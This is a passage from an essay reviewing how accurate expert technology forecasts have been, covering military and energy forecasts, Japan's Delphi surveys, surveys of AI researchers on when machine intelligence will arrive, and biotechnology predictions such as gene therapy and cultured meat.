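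Kott and Perconti used a similar design for military technology and found the forecasts much more accurate. They searched publications from 1990 to 2000 for forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 and extracted 81 statements from five groups of sources, one of which was a novel by Ralph Peters, a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior civilian scientists employed by the Army then judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a complete system that had passed its tests. They did not require any army to have adopted it, because adoption depends on wars and budgets as much as on technology. The study therefore mostly tests forecasts of feasibility.

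The average score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a half-true forecast earned 0.5. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Whether or not the predicted system existed, 89% of the forecasts had pointed to a line of research that was still active and had made significant progress. The gap between 76% and 89% is a rough measure of how much better the forecasters did on direction than on dates, and it is smaller than the popular view suggests. But the study's researchers judged the progress themselves, and the test is generous because an army laboratory can keep a disappointing idea alive for decades.

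The 76% and the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long lead times measure different things, although Kott and Perconti compare them. Suppose that in 1995 an analyst predicted a guided mortar round for 2020, and it arrived in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because under the 30% rule the round had to arrive between mid-2012 and mid-2027. The same forecasters could therefore be good at predicting what would exist by a certain year but poor at predicting when it would appear.

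The study has other weaknesses. It removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible, if research succeeds" into a flat prediction, which may have made some forecasters look worse than they were. It was published in 2018, two years before the forecasts' deadline, so it may omit a few technologies that arrived in between. It also notes that nobody counted the military technologies that appeared by 2020 without being forecast.

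Kott and Perconti summarise a smaller study by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011), which covers an even longer period. In 1981 a panel considered 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved correct. This is a better test of direction than most because it includes predictions of what would not happen, so a forecaster could not do well by saying yes to everything. But the test is very small, and someone tossing a coin for each scenario would get 13 or more right about 5% of the time.

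The forecasting service TechCast reports much smaller errors. Its panel of experts predicts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. KMWorld's *The Future of the Future* describes several technologies that arrived within roughly three years of the forecast. If all TechCast's ten-year forecasts were that close, it would be far more accurate than the forecasters in the Tauri Group's documents, which would be good evidence against the noise claim. But TechCast is reporting on itself, and its tally covers technologies that have arrived. Leaving out those that are overdue may make its errors look smaller than they are.

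### Japan's national surveys

Since 1971 Japan has surveyed specialists about every five years on what science and technology will achieve over the next three decades. The surveys use the Delphi method, which polls experts anonymously over several rounds and shows them the group's answers in between. The published forecast is the median year. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that panels of experts reviewed the first five surveys, which covered between 644 and 1,149 topics each, and judged that about 70% of the topics had come true, at least in part. The remaining 30% hardly shrank as the years passed. Those topics had turned out to be impossible to achieve within a few decades, or nobody wanted them any more.

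Some of that 30% may still come true, but a failure rate that high after up to forty years is evidence against the idea that experts nearly always get directions right.

The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) shows what share of each survey's forecasts had come true roughly twenty years after it was made.

| Survey | Assessed in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
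|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The falling numbers in the "fully realised" column don't necessarily mean that Japanese experts got worse at forecasting. Short-range topics made up about 24% of the first survey but less than 2% of the fifth. Later surveys also asked more often about widespread use, which depends on society as well as on engineers. Assessors tend to mark these topics as partly realised.

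Yokoo says that the forecasts usually looked fifteen to twenty years ahead, so many of the predicted years had passed by the time of these assessments. The table implies that most of those forecasts were too early if only full realisation counts, but that most may have been on time or too late if partial realisation counts. The assessors deliberately did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because they often could not say in which year a topic had been realised.

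In 1977 the experts expected a practical way of preventing cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. In 1982 the forecast moved to 1999 or 2003, depending on the panel, then to 2002 or 2005 in the 1987 survey and 2007 or 2011 in the 1992 survey. Each forecast put the goal fifteen to twenty-one years away. It had still not been reached at the end of 2009, so the date error of the 1977 forecast is −16 years or worse. The forecast date for urban traffic control also slipped, from 1983 in the first survey to 2003 in the fifth. This repetition shows that the dates were of little use, though it doesn't prove bad reasoning, because sound reasoning would also keep giving similar waits if the yearly chance of success were constant.

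Other topics came true well before their predicted dates. Among topics predicted for a year after the assessment, 20–30% had already come true at least in part. In the life sciences, the fifth survey had 46 topics with predicted dates after 2010, and by the end of 2009 assessors judged 29 of them fully or partly realised. Energy and space had only one or two such topics each.

The later forecast for cloning was less accurate than the earlier one. The first survey predicted a technique for copying laboratory animals from body cells by 2000. A survey carried out just before February 1997 put the cloning of livestock from such cells in 2015. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep that month, so the first forecast was three years too late and the later one eighteen, although its experts had a quarter of a century more biology to draw on. Yokoo blames the Delphi method, which reports the median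 and so hides the forecasts of the few people who see a breakthrough coming. Yokoo also warns against assuming that anything in the life sciences must take a long time.

The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) extended the check to 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, and again found that about 70% had come true at least in part. The institute's staff first looked for press releases and news reports, then asked a network of experts about the doubtful cases. The stable figure partly reflects policy as well as forecasting skill. Cuhls (2016) notes that Japanese foresight is meant to shape the future as well as predict it. A government that funds what its experts call important helps make some of their forecasts come true.

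### The falling cost of clean energy

Specialists in wind and solar power correctly expected costs to fall but were wrong about how fast. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) looked at six energy technologies whose future costs experts had been asked to estimate. They produced rival forecasts from two simple models, starting from various years in the past. One model, Wright's law, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, and the other, a version of Moore's law, assumes that it falls by a fixed percentage every year.

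The models forecast 2019 costs better than the experts did. Their central forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges were more likely to include them. Almost all the forecasts, from both experts and models, were too pessimistic. For 2030, the experts again gave mostly narrower ranges than the models did, so they may still be overconfident.

These are forecasts of cost, but an error in how fast costs fall also produces an error in the date when they will reach a given level. If an expert expects the cost of solar panels to fall by 5% a year and it actually falls by 15%, the expert will predict that it will halve in 13.5 years when it will actually halve in 4.3, a date error of about +9 years. Cotra made the same mistake about algorithms, though the solar industry has much better data.

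The errors can show up quickly. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind specialists surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what experts had predicted in 2015. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many newer projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

Experts may underestimate cost declines partly because they fear embarrassment. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though solar power's costs have fallen that much in that time. Quartz adds that renewable energy costs have fallen faster than forecast, but adoption has lagged. A technology's price can therefore fall faster than forecast even when its adoption is behind schedule, as the distinction between feasibility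 and deployment suggests.

This is the best evidence in the record for the comparison claim, because experts and models faced the same questions. But one of the paper's authors warns, in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that the test covers only one period and a group of related technologies. A period of cheap materials or generous subsidies could have made all the forecasts look too pessimistic at once, so the results for the six technologies are not six independent tests.

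The models also need data that a new technology doesn't have, but experts can help by assessing the design instead of forecasting its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which specialists rate how complex a design is and how much each unit has to be customised. A model turns those ratings into a rate of cost decline. In tests on solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar plants, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. Experts understood the machines well but did poorly when asked to turn that knowledge into a price.

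### Futurists and specialists

Many notorious wrong dates come from professional futurists, who are often not specialists in what they predict. The programmer Dan Luu scored people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old and precise enough to check. Patrick Dixon got 10% right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu thinks they applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential progress, to fields they knew superficially.

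For contrast, Luu scored Steve Yegge, a software engineer who had worked at Amazon and Google, and found 50% of his predictions correct. Microsoft's former leaders gave dates too vague to score, but Luu considered their view of which technologies would matter uncannily accurate. He attributes their success to deep knowledge of the field and a habit of learning from past errors. He chose these people from memory because he knew they had done well, so the comparison cannot show that specialists are generally better, though it does show that a futurist's failures shouldn't count against engineers.

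Kurzweil's record also shows how forecasts based on trend lines can go wrong. In 2001 he said that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and predicted that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu puts the annual rise at 0.3 years for the world and 0.2 for the United States, and says that growth was steady or slowing. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. He had started from a rate that was too high and assumed that it would accelerate, whereas the models that beat the energy experts used measured costs and a fixed rule.

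### Generous judges and selective archives

All this evidence depends on people judging, years later, whether a prediction came true. They may grade vague forecasts generously, and the forecasts that survive to be graded may be the memorable ones.

Old forecasts are hard to grade reliably. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy on a list of predictions that Luu scored at 7%. The topics that Japanese assessors called partly realised in 2009 included explaining the link between thought and neuron activity, and building artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. That forecast could be right or wrong depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

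Generous judging can only raise the scores, though. Stricter judges would have produced figures even lower than 14% for long-range dates and 45% for Kahn and Wiener, so the evidence that distant dates are unreliable still holds. The evidence that experts are good at directions is less secure, because a loosely worded event is easier to call realised than a number, and expert forecasts are more often loosely worded than forecasts based on trend lines. Some of the advantage that Fye and colleagues found for experts on whether something would happen may come from vaguer wording. The problem is smaller where judges use an independent check. Andy Hines, a futurist who calls himself a soft grader, reviewed Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts again and found that 49% had clearly occurred, close to the panel's figure. He thought another 25% had come close, and a more lenient judge could have counted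 those too, for a score of 74%.

The objection about archives is weaker here than against collections of famous blunders, because Albright scored all hundred items on Kahn and Wiener's list and the Japanese panels reviewed whole surveys, so nobody could drop the misses. Selection is still possible earlier, in the choice of which forecasts to study. Kott and Perconti remark on the "uncanny accuracy" of some of the technology in Peters's novel, and they might never have noticed a less prescient thriller. The Tauri Group determined the outcome of only about half of the forecasts it considered assessable. That half may contain too many successes, because announcements and reviews make it easier to confirm that a product reached the market than that it never existed.

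In *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal post, Muehlhauser gave his impression that past futurists had judged feasibility well but were often too optimistic about timelines. That may still be right, but he could not confirm it when he looked for systematic evidence. He concluded in 2019 that he could learn little from the old forecasting exercises, mainly because so few forecasts were precise, came with probabilities or had a baseline.

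### Noise, bias and comparison

This record supports the noise claim well for lead times above ten years. Only one in seven such forecasts was accurate to within 30%, and the Japanese surveys contain errors of more than fifteen years in both directions. The claim is weaker for shorter lead times, where nearly four in ten forecasts fell within a fairly narrow window.

There is little evidence that experts' dates are generally too early. Fye and colleagues found no bias in either direction, though events that had not yet happened may have hidden one, and lists with a single deadline cannot show whether one exists. In particular fields, though, there was a bias: specialists' dates were too late for the cost of clean energy and for much of the life sciences, and too early for traffic control. This partly fits the idea that technologies become feasible sooner than forecast but are deployed later.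 Preventing the spread of cancer is an exception, because it was a problem of feasibility and experts' dates for it have been too early since the 1970s.

Simple models forecast energy costs more accurately than experts, and quantitative methods probably predict dates better wherever a long series of measurements exists. None of these studies compared specialists with skilled generalist forecasters on the same questions. They also give no reason to think that another method would have predicted the date of an invention more accurately when there was no trend to extend.

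## Experiments on how experts produce dates

Experts who give a date may often not have had one in mind before they were asked, although checking an old forecast against events assumes that they did and that they reported it. Few AI researchers have ever worked out the year in which machines will be able to do everything people can, so many may invent an answer when surveyed, and the wording of the question can shape that answer. Experimenters can test this by asking two randomly chosen groups the same question in different words. Large random groups hold nearly the same beliefs on average, so if their answers differ widely, the wording is responsible.

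### A year or a probability

AI Impacts ran such tests in its surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the latest of these, which 2,778 researchers answered. For every question about timing, half the respondents said in how many years an event would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half said how likely it was within 10, 20 and 50 years. (One question used 40 years instead of 50, a mistake in an earlier survey that AI Impacts kept so that results would stay comparable.)

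The best-known question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years among respondents who gave years, and after 34 years among those who gave probabilities.

This change should not affect a researcher with a settled belief, because both forms of the question ask for points on the same curve of probability over time. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers to each form separately. The median respondent who gave years gave twenty years for a 50% chance of HLMI. Half of that group therefore thought arrival within twenty years was at least 50% likely. If the group that gave probabilities believed the same, its median probability for twenty years should also have been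 50%, but it was 30% and did not reach 50% until forty years.

The gap also appears for retail sales, a job much easier to picture than HLMI, so vagueness about HLMI can't be the whole explanation. When asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier. When asked how likely this was by 2043, half of the respondents gave a probability of 50% or less.

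Asking for probabilities produced later dates in all three surveys, and Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question is more accurate. When a question names ten, twenty and forty years, people with no firm view may spread their probabilities across those years. Medians from the two forms are not comparable.

### Tasks or occupations

A second experiment varied the event that experts were asked to date. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) received 1,714 responses about HLMI and 774, from other participants, about full automation of labour, defined as the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation.

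These dates are in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation. Full automation therefore can't come after HLMI, and its probability by any given year should be at least as high. Respondents placed it 69 years later. Nobody answered both questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves, and the inconsistency appears only when the random groups are compared.

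The median answers in Adamczewski's data show the effects of both changes in wording.

| Event | Years until 10%, 50% and 90% likely | Probability within fixed periods |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Full automation (every occupation) | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and cannot explain it, but they point to two other differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance within forty years and full automation a 10% chance within fifty. For disruption alone to account for that, they would have to think it about 80% likely that something will seriously disrupt science first.

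The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before dating full automation, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of an occupation that is hard to automate will probably give a later date for the whole economy. The phrase "every task" covers the same hard cases but doesn't bring any of them to mind.

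In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) added two possible explanations that came up while they were testing the questions. People may think of physical work when they hear "occupations" but not when they hear "tasks". The respondents' examples count against this, because the category they most often named as the last to be automated was computer and mathematical work, followed by the sciences. People may also have answered about adoption, even though both questions told them to think only of feasibility. This confusion seems likely, because it is hard to imagine a surgeon's job disappearing without thinking of hospitals, licences and patients, but the answers don't show how common it was. AI Impacts could separate some of these causes by moving the questions about particular jobs to the end for half the respondents, or by giving everyone the sentence about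 disruption.

The surveys also contain an indirect estimate, based on what fraction of the way to human-level performance respondents said their own area of AI had come since they began working in it. If an area has covered 20% of the distance in five years, the remaining 80% will take another twenty years at the same speed. The median of these projections was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI than to the 93 they gave for full automation. This does not show that the earlier date is right, because HLMI cannot arrive until the slowest area reaches human level, and the calculation ignores the acceleration that most respondents reported.

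### From three answers to a headline year

Analysts calculated the 2047 date by turning each respondent's three answers into a curve and then combining the curves. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these steps affect the result.

AI Impacts fitted each respondent's answers with a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves with two adjustable numbers. Such a curve can match two points exactly but usually not three, so AI Impacts chose the one that minimized the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. This method gives a gap of five percentage points the same weight at 50% as at 99%, although near certainty it is a much bigger change of opinion. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it more than 99.9%. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers.

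However, replacing the curves hardly changed the pooled forecast. He tried a different measure of error, and then curves of his own design that pass exactly through all three points. He sells a product that includes those curves, so he had no obvious reason to play down their effect.

The pooling method matters more. AI Impacts took the average of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski preferred the median. If three researchers give HLMI a 2%, 5% and 80% chance of arriving by 2040, the average is 29% and the median is 5%. If the same three give 30%, 95% and 98% for 2100, the average is 74% and the median is 95%. A median curve therefore tends to start lower and end higher, which makes the forecast look more certain. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would give a useless result, because some respondents answered "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million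 years. The average wait for a 50% chance of full automation is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70.

Adamczewski also merged the questions about tasks and occupations, giving them equal weight. The table compares his result with the published method.

| Forecast | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, averaged | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
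| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His figure of 2110 for full automation is six years earlier than the published one. When he kept the HLMI and full automation questions separate, his methods gave almost the same 50% years as the originals. Pooling mainly changes the early and late ends of the forecast, and the headline year depends mostly on which question the analyst reports. Readers have usually seen results for only one of the questions. Of the first twenty articles he found citing the survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six of those reported only HLMI, and one reported both.

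Merging the questions prevents that kind of selection, but 2073 is not necessarily a better forecast. If one of the wordings misled people, averaging it with the other keeps half the mistake. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is. In his defence, AI Impacts had already merged the answers given as years with those given as probabilities, which also differ by a factor of two.

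A single year also hides how much the respondents disagree. For automation by 2048, the middle half of his merged forecasts runs from 1% to 60%. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, a large group of respondents gives probabilities near zero and another gives probabilities near 100%. A pooled probability of around 50% can therefore come from people who are nearly sure of opposite things, so it would be a mistake to read it as the view of a typical, undecided expert.

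### Predicting your own work and other people's

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted an average of 33.9 days but took an average of 55.5. Even their estimates of how long they would need if everything went as badly as possible averaged only 48.6 days. About 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

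In another of the experiments, observers who predicted when somebody else would finish a task tended to name a date that was too late. People planning their own work mostly imagined the steps ahead of them, while observers paid more attention to how long things had taken before. When the experimenters told people to connect their past experience with the task in front of them, their predictions were no longer too optimistic.

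This gives a reason to distrust an engineer's date for the engineer's own product. It is a weaker reason to think that the dates in surveys of a whole field are too early, because people other than the respondent would do most of the work that leads to HLMI. A researcher forecasting HLMI is partly a planner and partly an observer, and the experiments suggest that planners and observers err in opposite directions. The students also knew that a thesis could be finished and roughly how to do it, so nobody can work out from their three-week delay how many years to add to a forecast for an invention that may need an unknown method.

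In 1984 Frederick Parenté and colleagues tested whether people can improve on their first answers. They used the Delphi method, which polls people repeatedly, and scored predictions of whether events would happen separately from predictions of when. According to later accounts, answering again improved the dates but not the yes-or-no predictions, and it helped more than seeing other people's answers. If so, people's first answers about timing don't use everything they know. But the experiment compared early rounds with later ones, so it doesn't establish that predicting when is generally harder than predicting whether.

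*Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) reports an earlier Delphi experiment in which eight groups of about twenty students and graduates answered short-range prediction questions. The spread of a group's answers and its rating of its own knowledge were more closely related to accuracy on these questions than on questions of fact. Disagreement may therefore be a useful warning about a near-term forecast. A short experiment cannot test whether it is as informative about an event fifty years away.

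### Asking experts what other experts will say

A dispute in late 2025 showed that even professional forecasting researchers can lose track of what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks several hundred specialists for predictions about AI. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability that rapid progress would occur.

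Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the answers were predicted vote shares, not probabilities. A member who was 51% sure that 30% of the panel would choose slow progress would answer 30%, and so would a member who was 99% sure of it.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, works out when the difference matters. Suppose a panel member thinks rapid progress is 23% likely and expects the whole panel to recognise it if it happens. The vote for "rapid" will be either 100% or zero, so the expected vote is 23%, the same as the probability. Now suppose the member instead expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 10% to choose it by mistake if not. The expected vote becomes 0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 10%, or about 26%, even though the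 member still thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The gap widens as the member's trust in the panel falls.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores the squared error, which rewards members for giving the expected vote. If it scored the absolute error, the member who trusts the panel completely should answer zero, because that is the more likely result. Few people are likely to work this out during a long survey in which the descriptions of the three scenarios alone ran to several pages. One superforecaster who responded later said he had misread the question, and titotal concluded that nobody can be sure which question the others were answering.

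The institute chose this design because people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but they can count the panel's votes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had proposed this kind of scoring, in which forecasters predict other forecasters' judgements, for subjects that are hard to score objectively. Karger also argued that it separates a stubborn expert's private opinion from what that expert expects informed colleagues to conclude. titotal replied that a single answer cannot separate them, because it mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. titotal proposed asking directly for the probability of each scenario, and then asking separately about the vote.

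The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress. The correction affects one of eighteen questions, and the institute maintained that its main findings did not depend on it.

Bouchard's other complaint is harder to settle. The slow scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher, and Bouchard thought that presenting this as the minimum would push respondents towards expecting fast progress. One of the report's authors replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. Both may be right, about different respondents. Unlike AI Impacts, the institute asked this question in only one form, so the size of the effect cannot be measured from its answers. The same author said, however, that the panel was running separate tests of framing.

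### How far the wording matters for real timelines

The AI Impacts experiments establish a minimum error before the event happens. Full automation cannot come after HLMI, so if HLMI arrives before 2081, the median for full automation was at least 35 years too late. If HLMI arrives in 2081 or later, the HLMI median was at least 34 years too early. This supports the noise claim for distant dates but not the bias claim, because the experiments cannot show which median is closer to the truth.

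The experiments also don't show that experts know nothing about timing. People who have no settled date for HLMI may still have a good idea of when AI will beat a particular benchmark or when a product will ship. Wording affected answers to the retail salesperson question, which is a reason for caution even with narrower milestones, but it would be wrong to apply a 69-year gap to a forecast of next year's models.

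Changes over time are more informative if the wording stays the same. A 2019 survey reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable. Between 2022 and 2023, the questions about HLMI were nearly identical, and the shift towards earlier dates was too large to be explained by whether the question asked for years or probabilities. In 2023, even the form of the question that produces later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both forms combined in 2022.

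## The forecasting record in biotechnology

Regulators publish the approval date of each new medicine, so forecasts in biotechnology are easier to check than forecasts of machine intelligence. The stages of development are also easy to tell apart. Someone has to show that a treatment works in principle, test it in people, satisfy a regulator, manufacture it to a consistent standard and find someone to pay for it. A scientist who thinks only of the first stage will predict too early a date, as the model of sequential steps implies. Many forecasts in the field were too early, and many of the predicted treatments never arrived, but the vaccine experts in one survey gave dates that were too late.

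### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats a disease by changing the patient's genes, often with a modified virus that carries a working gene into the cells. The idea dates from the 1970s. *Promises Past and Future* (Hilberg, Kleinhout-Vliek and colleagues, 2025) compares recent press coverage with the hopes of 26 June 2000, when President Bill Clinton announced the first rough draft of the human genome. Clinton said that genome science would revolutionise the treatment of most human diseases, and thought it conceivable that "our children's children" would know the word "cancer" only as the name of a constellation.

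By August 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any human gene therapy for sale. Hilberg and colleagues date the first American approval to 2017, when the agency licensed Kymriah for a form of leukaemia. It approved Luxturna, for an inherited form of vision loss, that December (Brennan, 2019, *Two Gene Therapy Approvals Headline CBER’s FY 2018 Report*).

These promises did not name a year for the first treatment, so the seventeen-year wait does not count as a date error. They were forecasts of direction, and the only deadline among them was two generations away. Gene therapy's reputation for lateness seems to come more from disappointment than from missed dates.

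Even if a forecast had given a date, its error would depend on what counts as the first gene therapy. China approved one for cancer in 2003. A forecast of 2010 would have been seven years too late by that date and seven years too early by the American approval in 2017. Hilberg and colleagues found that published counts of approved products for 2023 ranged from 22 to more than 100, depending on whether they included related cell and RNA treatments.

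Much of the delay came at the first stage, because researchers lacked a safe and reliable way to get genes into cells. In a July 2018 statement carried by MDedge, the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, said the field had reached an inflection point with the development of vectors that could deliver genes reliably. The death of Jesse Gelsinger, an eighteen-year-old volunteer, in a 1999 trial at the University of Pennsylvania caused further delay, and the field took years to recover.

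Paying for a gene therapy is still a problem after it is approved. EconoTimes' *FDA Approves First Gene Therapy for Eligible Children With Sanfilippo Syndrome* (2026) gives a list price of $3.95 million per patient for Fayuvi, which treats an inherited childhood disease. A forecaster could predict the year of approval correctly and still expect most patients to get the treatment years before they do.

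One forecast with a date comes from a review, cited by Hilberg and colleagues, of the opinions of 1,430 rare-disease researchers. The researchers expected genetic therapies to be the standard treatment for rare genetic diseases before 2036. There are thousands of such diseases and only a few dozen approved products, so approvals would have to speed up enormously for the forecast to come true for all of them.

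### Stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any kind of cell, so people hoped to use them to replace damaged tissue in the heart, brain and spinal cord. *Is belief larger than fact* (Bubela, Li and colleagues, 2012) compared 13,249 newspaper articles on stem-cell treatments with 3,404 registered clinical trials. The newspapers concentrated on embryonic cells and on neurological conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Most of the trials used adult blood-forming cells, which doctors were already using to treat blood cancers. Only 639 trials tested something new. Of those, 69 concerned neurological conditions, and one of the 69 used embryonic cells. The company Geron began that trial in October 2010 and stopped it thirteen months later, after treating four people. Geron said it was short of capital, so the delay came from funding rather than a failed result.

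Bubela and colleagues also quote two forecasts by the stem-cell biologist George Daley. In one, he reasoned that a new biotechnology takes about two decades to produce widely successful treatments, and so expected effective products in 10 to 15 years, which means 2022 to 2027 if counted from 2012. In the other, he thought it might take "the better part of this century" to truly harness cells as medicines. The forecasts don't contradict each other, because a few effective products would fulfill the first but not the second. A journalist could still quote either one as Daley's date for stem-cell medicine.

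James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin was the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, in 1998. In *Sweating the Details*, an interview with Gitschier (2008), he recalled several of his expectations, which had been wrong in both directions.

After James Thomson published his derivation of embryonic stem cells from monkeys in 1995, he assumed that a fertility laboratory would very quickly do the same with human embryos. None did, so he tried it himself. US law barred federal money for research that harmed embryos, and his university turned down a request for about $20,000, so the company Geron paid for the work. He then expected other scientists to produce new cell lines right away, but ten years later he was still using the same five. He had been too optimistic about what other people would do, partly because of politics and money.

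Thomson was too pessimistic about the biology. In about 2003 he hired Junying Yu to find a way to turn ordinary human cells back into stem cells, and told her that it was "probably like a 20-year problem". They published a method in 2007, about 16 years earlier than he had estimated. Thomson had been sure that the answer must be complicated, so nobody in the laboratory tried the best-known stem-cell genes. He thought in hindsight that they could have done so five years earlier and finished in a month or two.

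At the end of the interview, Thomson said he expected that in 10 to 20 years there would be "some stellar successes" in transplanting cells grown from embryonic stem cells, but also many failures. He thought transplants might cure diseases such as Parkinson's in limited cases, but that such cures would generally be extraordinarily difficult. He expected the cells to matter more as a research tool.

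That window runs from 2018 to 2028. FDA's *Approved Cellular and Gene Therapy Products* listed 53 products in August 2026, and none came from embryonic stem cells. This doesn't refute Thomson, because the list covers only the United States, he did not say a success had to be an approved product, and two years remain. His forecast is also hard to refute because it allows for both successes and failures. But it was much more cautious than newspaper coverage at the time, and the lack of any approved product after eighteen years supports that caution.

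### Newspaper breakthroughs from animal research

Studies that start from successful treatments miss the ones that failed. Bailey and Balls (2020), in *Clinical impact of high-profile animal-based research reported in the UK national press*, started from the promises instead. They searched British national newspapers from 1995 for reports of animal research that named a specific treatment, gene or biological pathway and claimed some promise for patients. They found forty articles covering 27 distinct breakthroughs, then searched trial registries, regulators' records and medical literature for the outcome of each.

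| Outcome by 2020 | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | an injectable cement for mending broken bones |
| Partial success | 3 | a daffodil extract for Alzheimer's disease |
| Inconclusive | 3 | cannabis for chronic pain |
| Failure | 20 | leptin injections for obesity |

Bailey works for Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal experiments, and the grading is strict. A success could be marked as partial if the animal data had not been crucial to it. That makes sense for judging animal research but not for judging a forecast. The daffodil extract, galantamine, is an approved treatment in several countries, so a forecaster who predicted its approval was right. Counting the partial successes gives 4 out of 27 (15%), and counting the inconclusive cases too gives 7 (26%).

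Other follow-up studies they cite found similarly low rates. One traced 101 publications in leading journals that described highly promising basic research. Twenty years later, those publications had led to five licensed drugs, only one of which was widely used. Another followed 76 highly cited animal studies, of which 28 had positive results in human trials and eight led to approved treatments.

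"Failure" in the table means only that nobody had approved the treatment by 2020, which is another case of censoring. Bailey and Balls listed drugs against the cancer-causing *ras* genes as a failure, but in 2021 the FDA approved sotorasib, which blocks the product of one mutated *ras* gene. Sotorasib works differently from the drugs of 1995, so a judge could reasonably mark that prediction as a success or a failure.

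Few of the newspaper claims named a date, but two that did were badly wrong. One company expected to have a general allergy vaccine on the British market within five years, by 2000. It had not arrived by 2020, so the date error was −20 years or worse. Another article reported that the first transplants of pig organs into people were expected "next year". Surgeons in Baltimore first gave a living patient a heart from a genetically modified pig in January 2022. Measured against that operation, the date error is −26 years, and such transplants are still experimental.

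### Cultured meat

Cultured meat is animal tissue grown from cells in a tank. Dullaghan (2021), in *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, collected 273 public predictions about it, mainly from companies and a handful of researchers. By January 2022, 90 predictions about when it would be on the market had come due. Ten were right, and the other 80 were too early.

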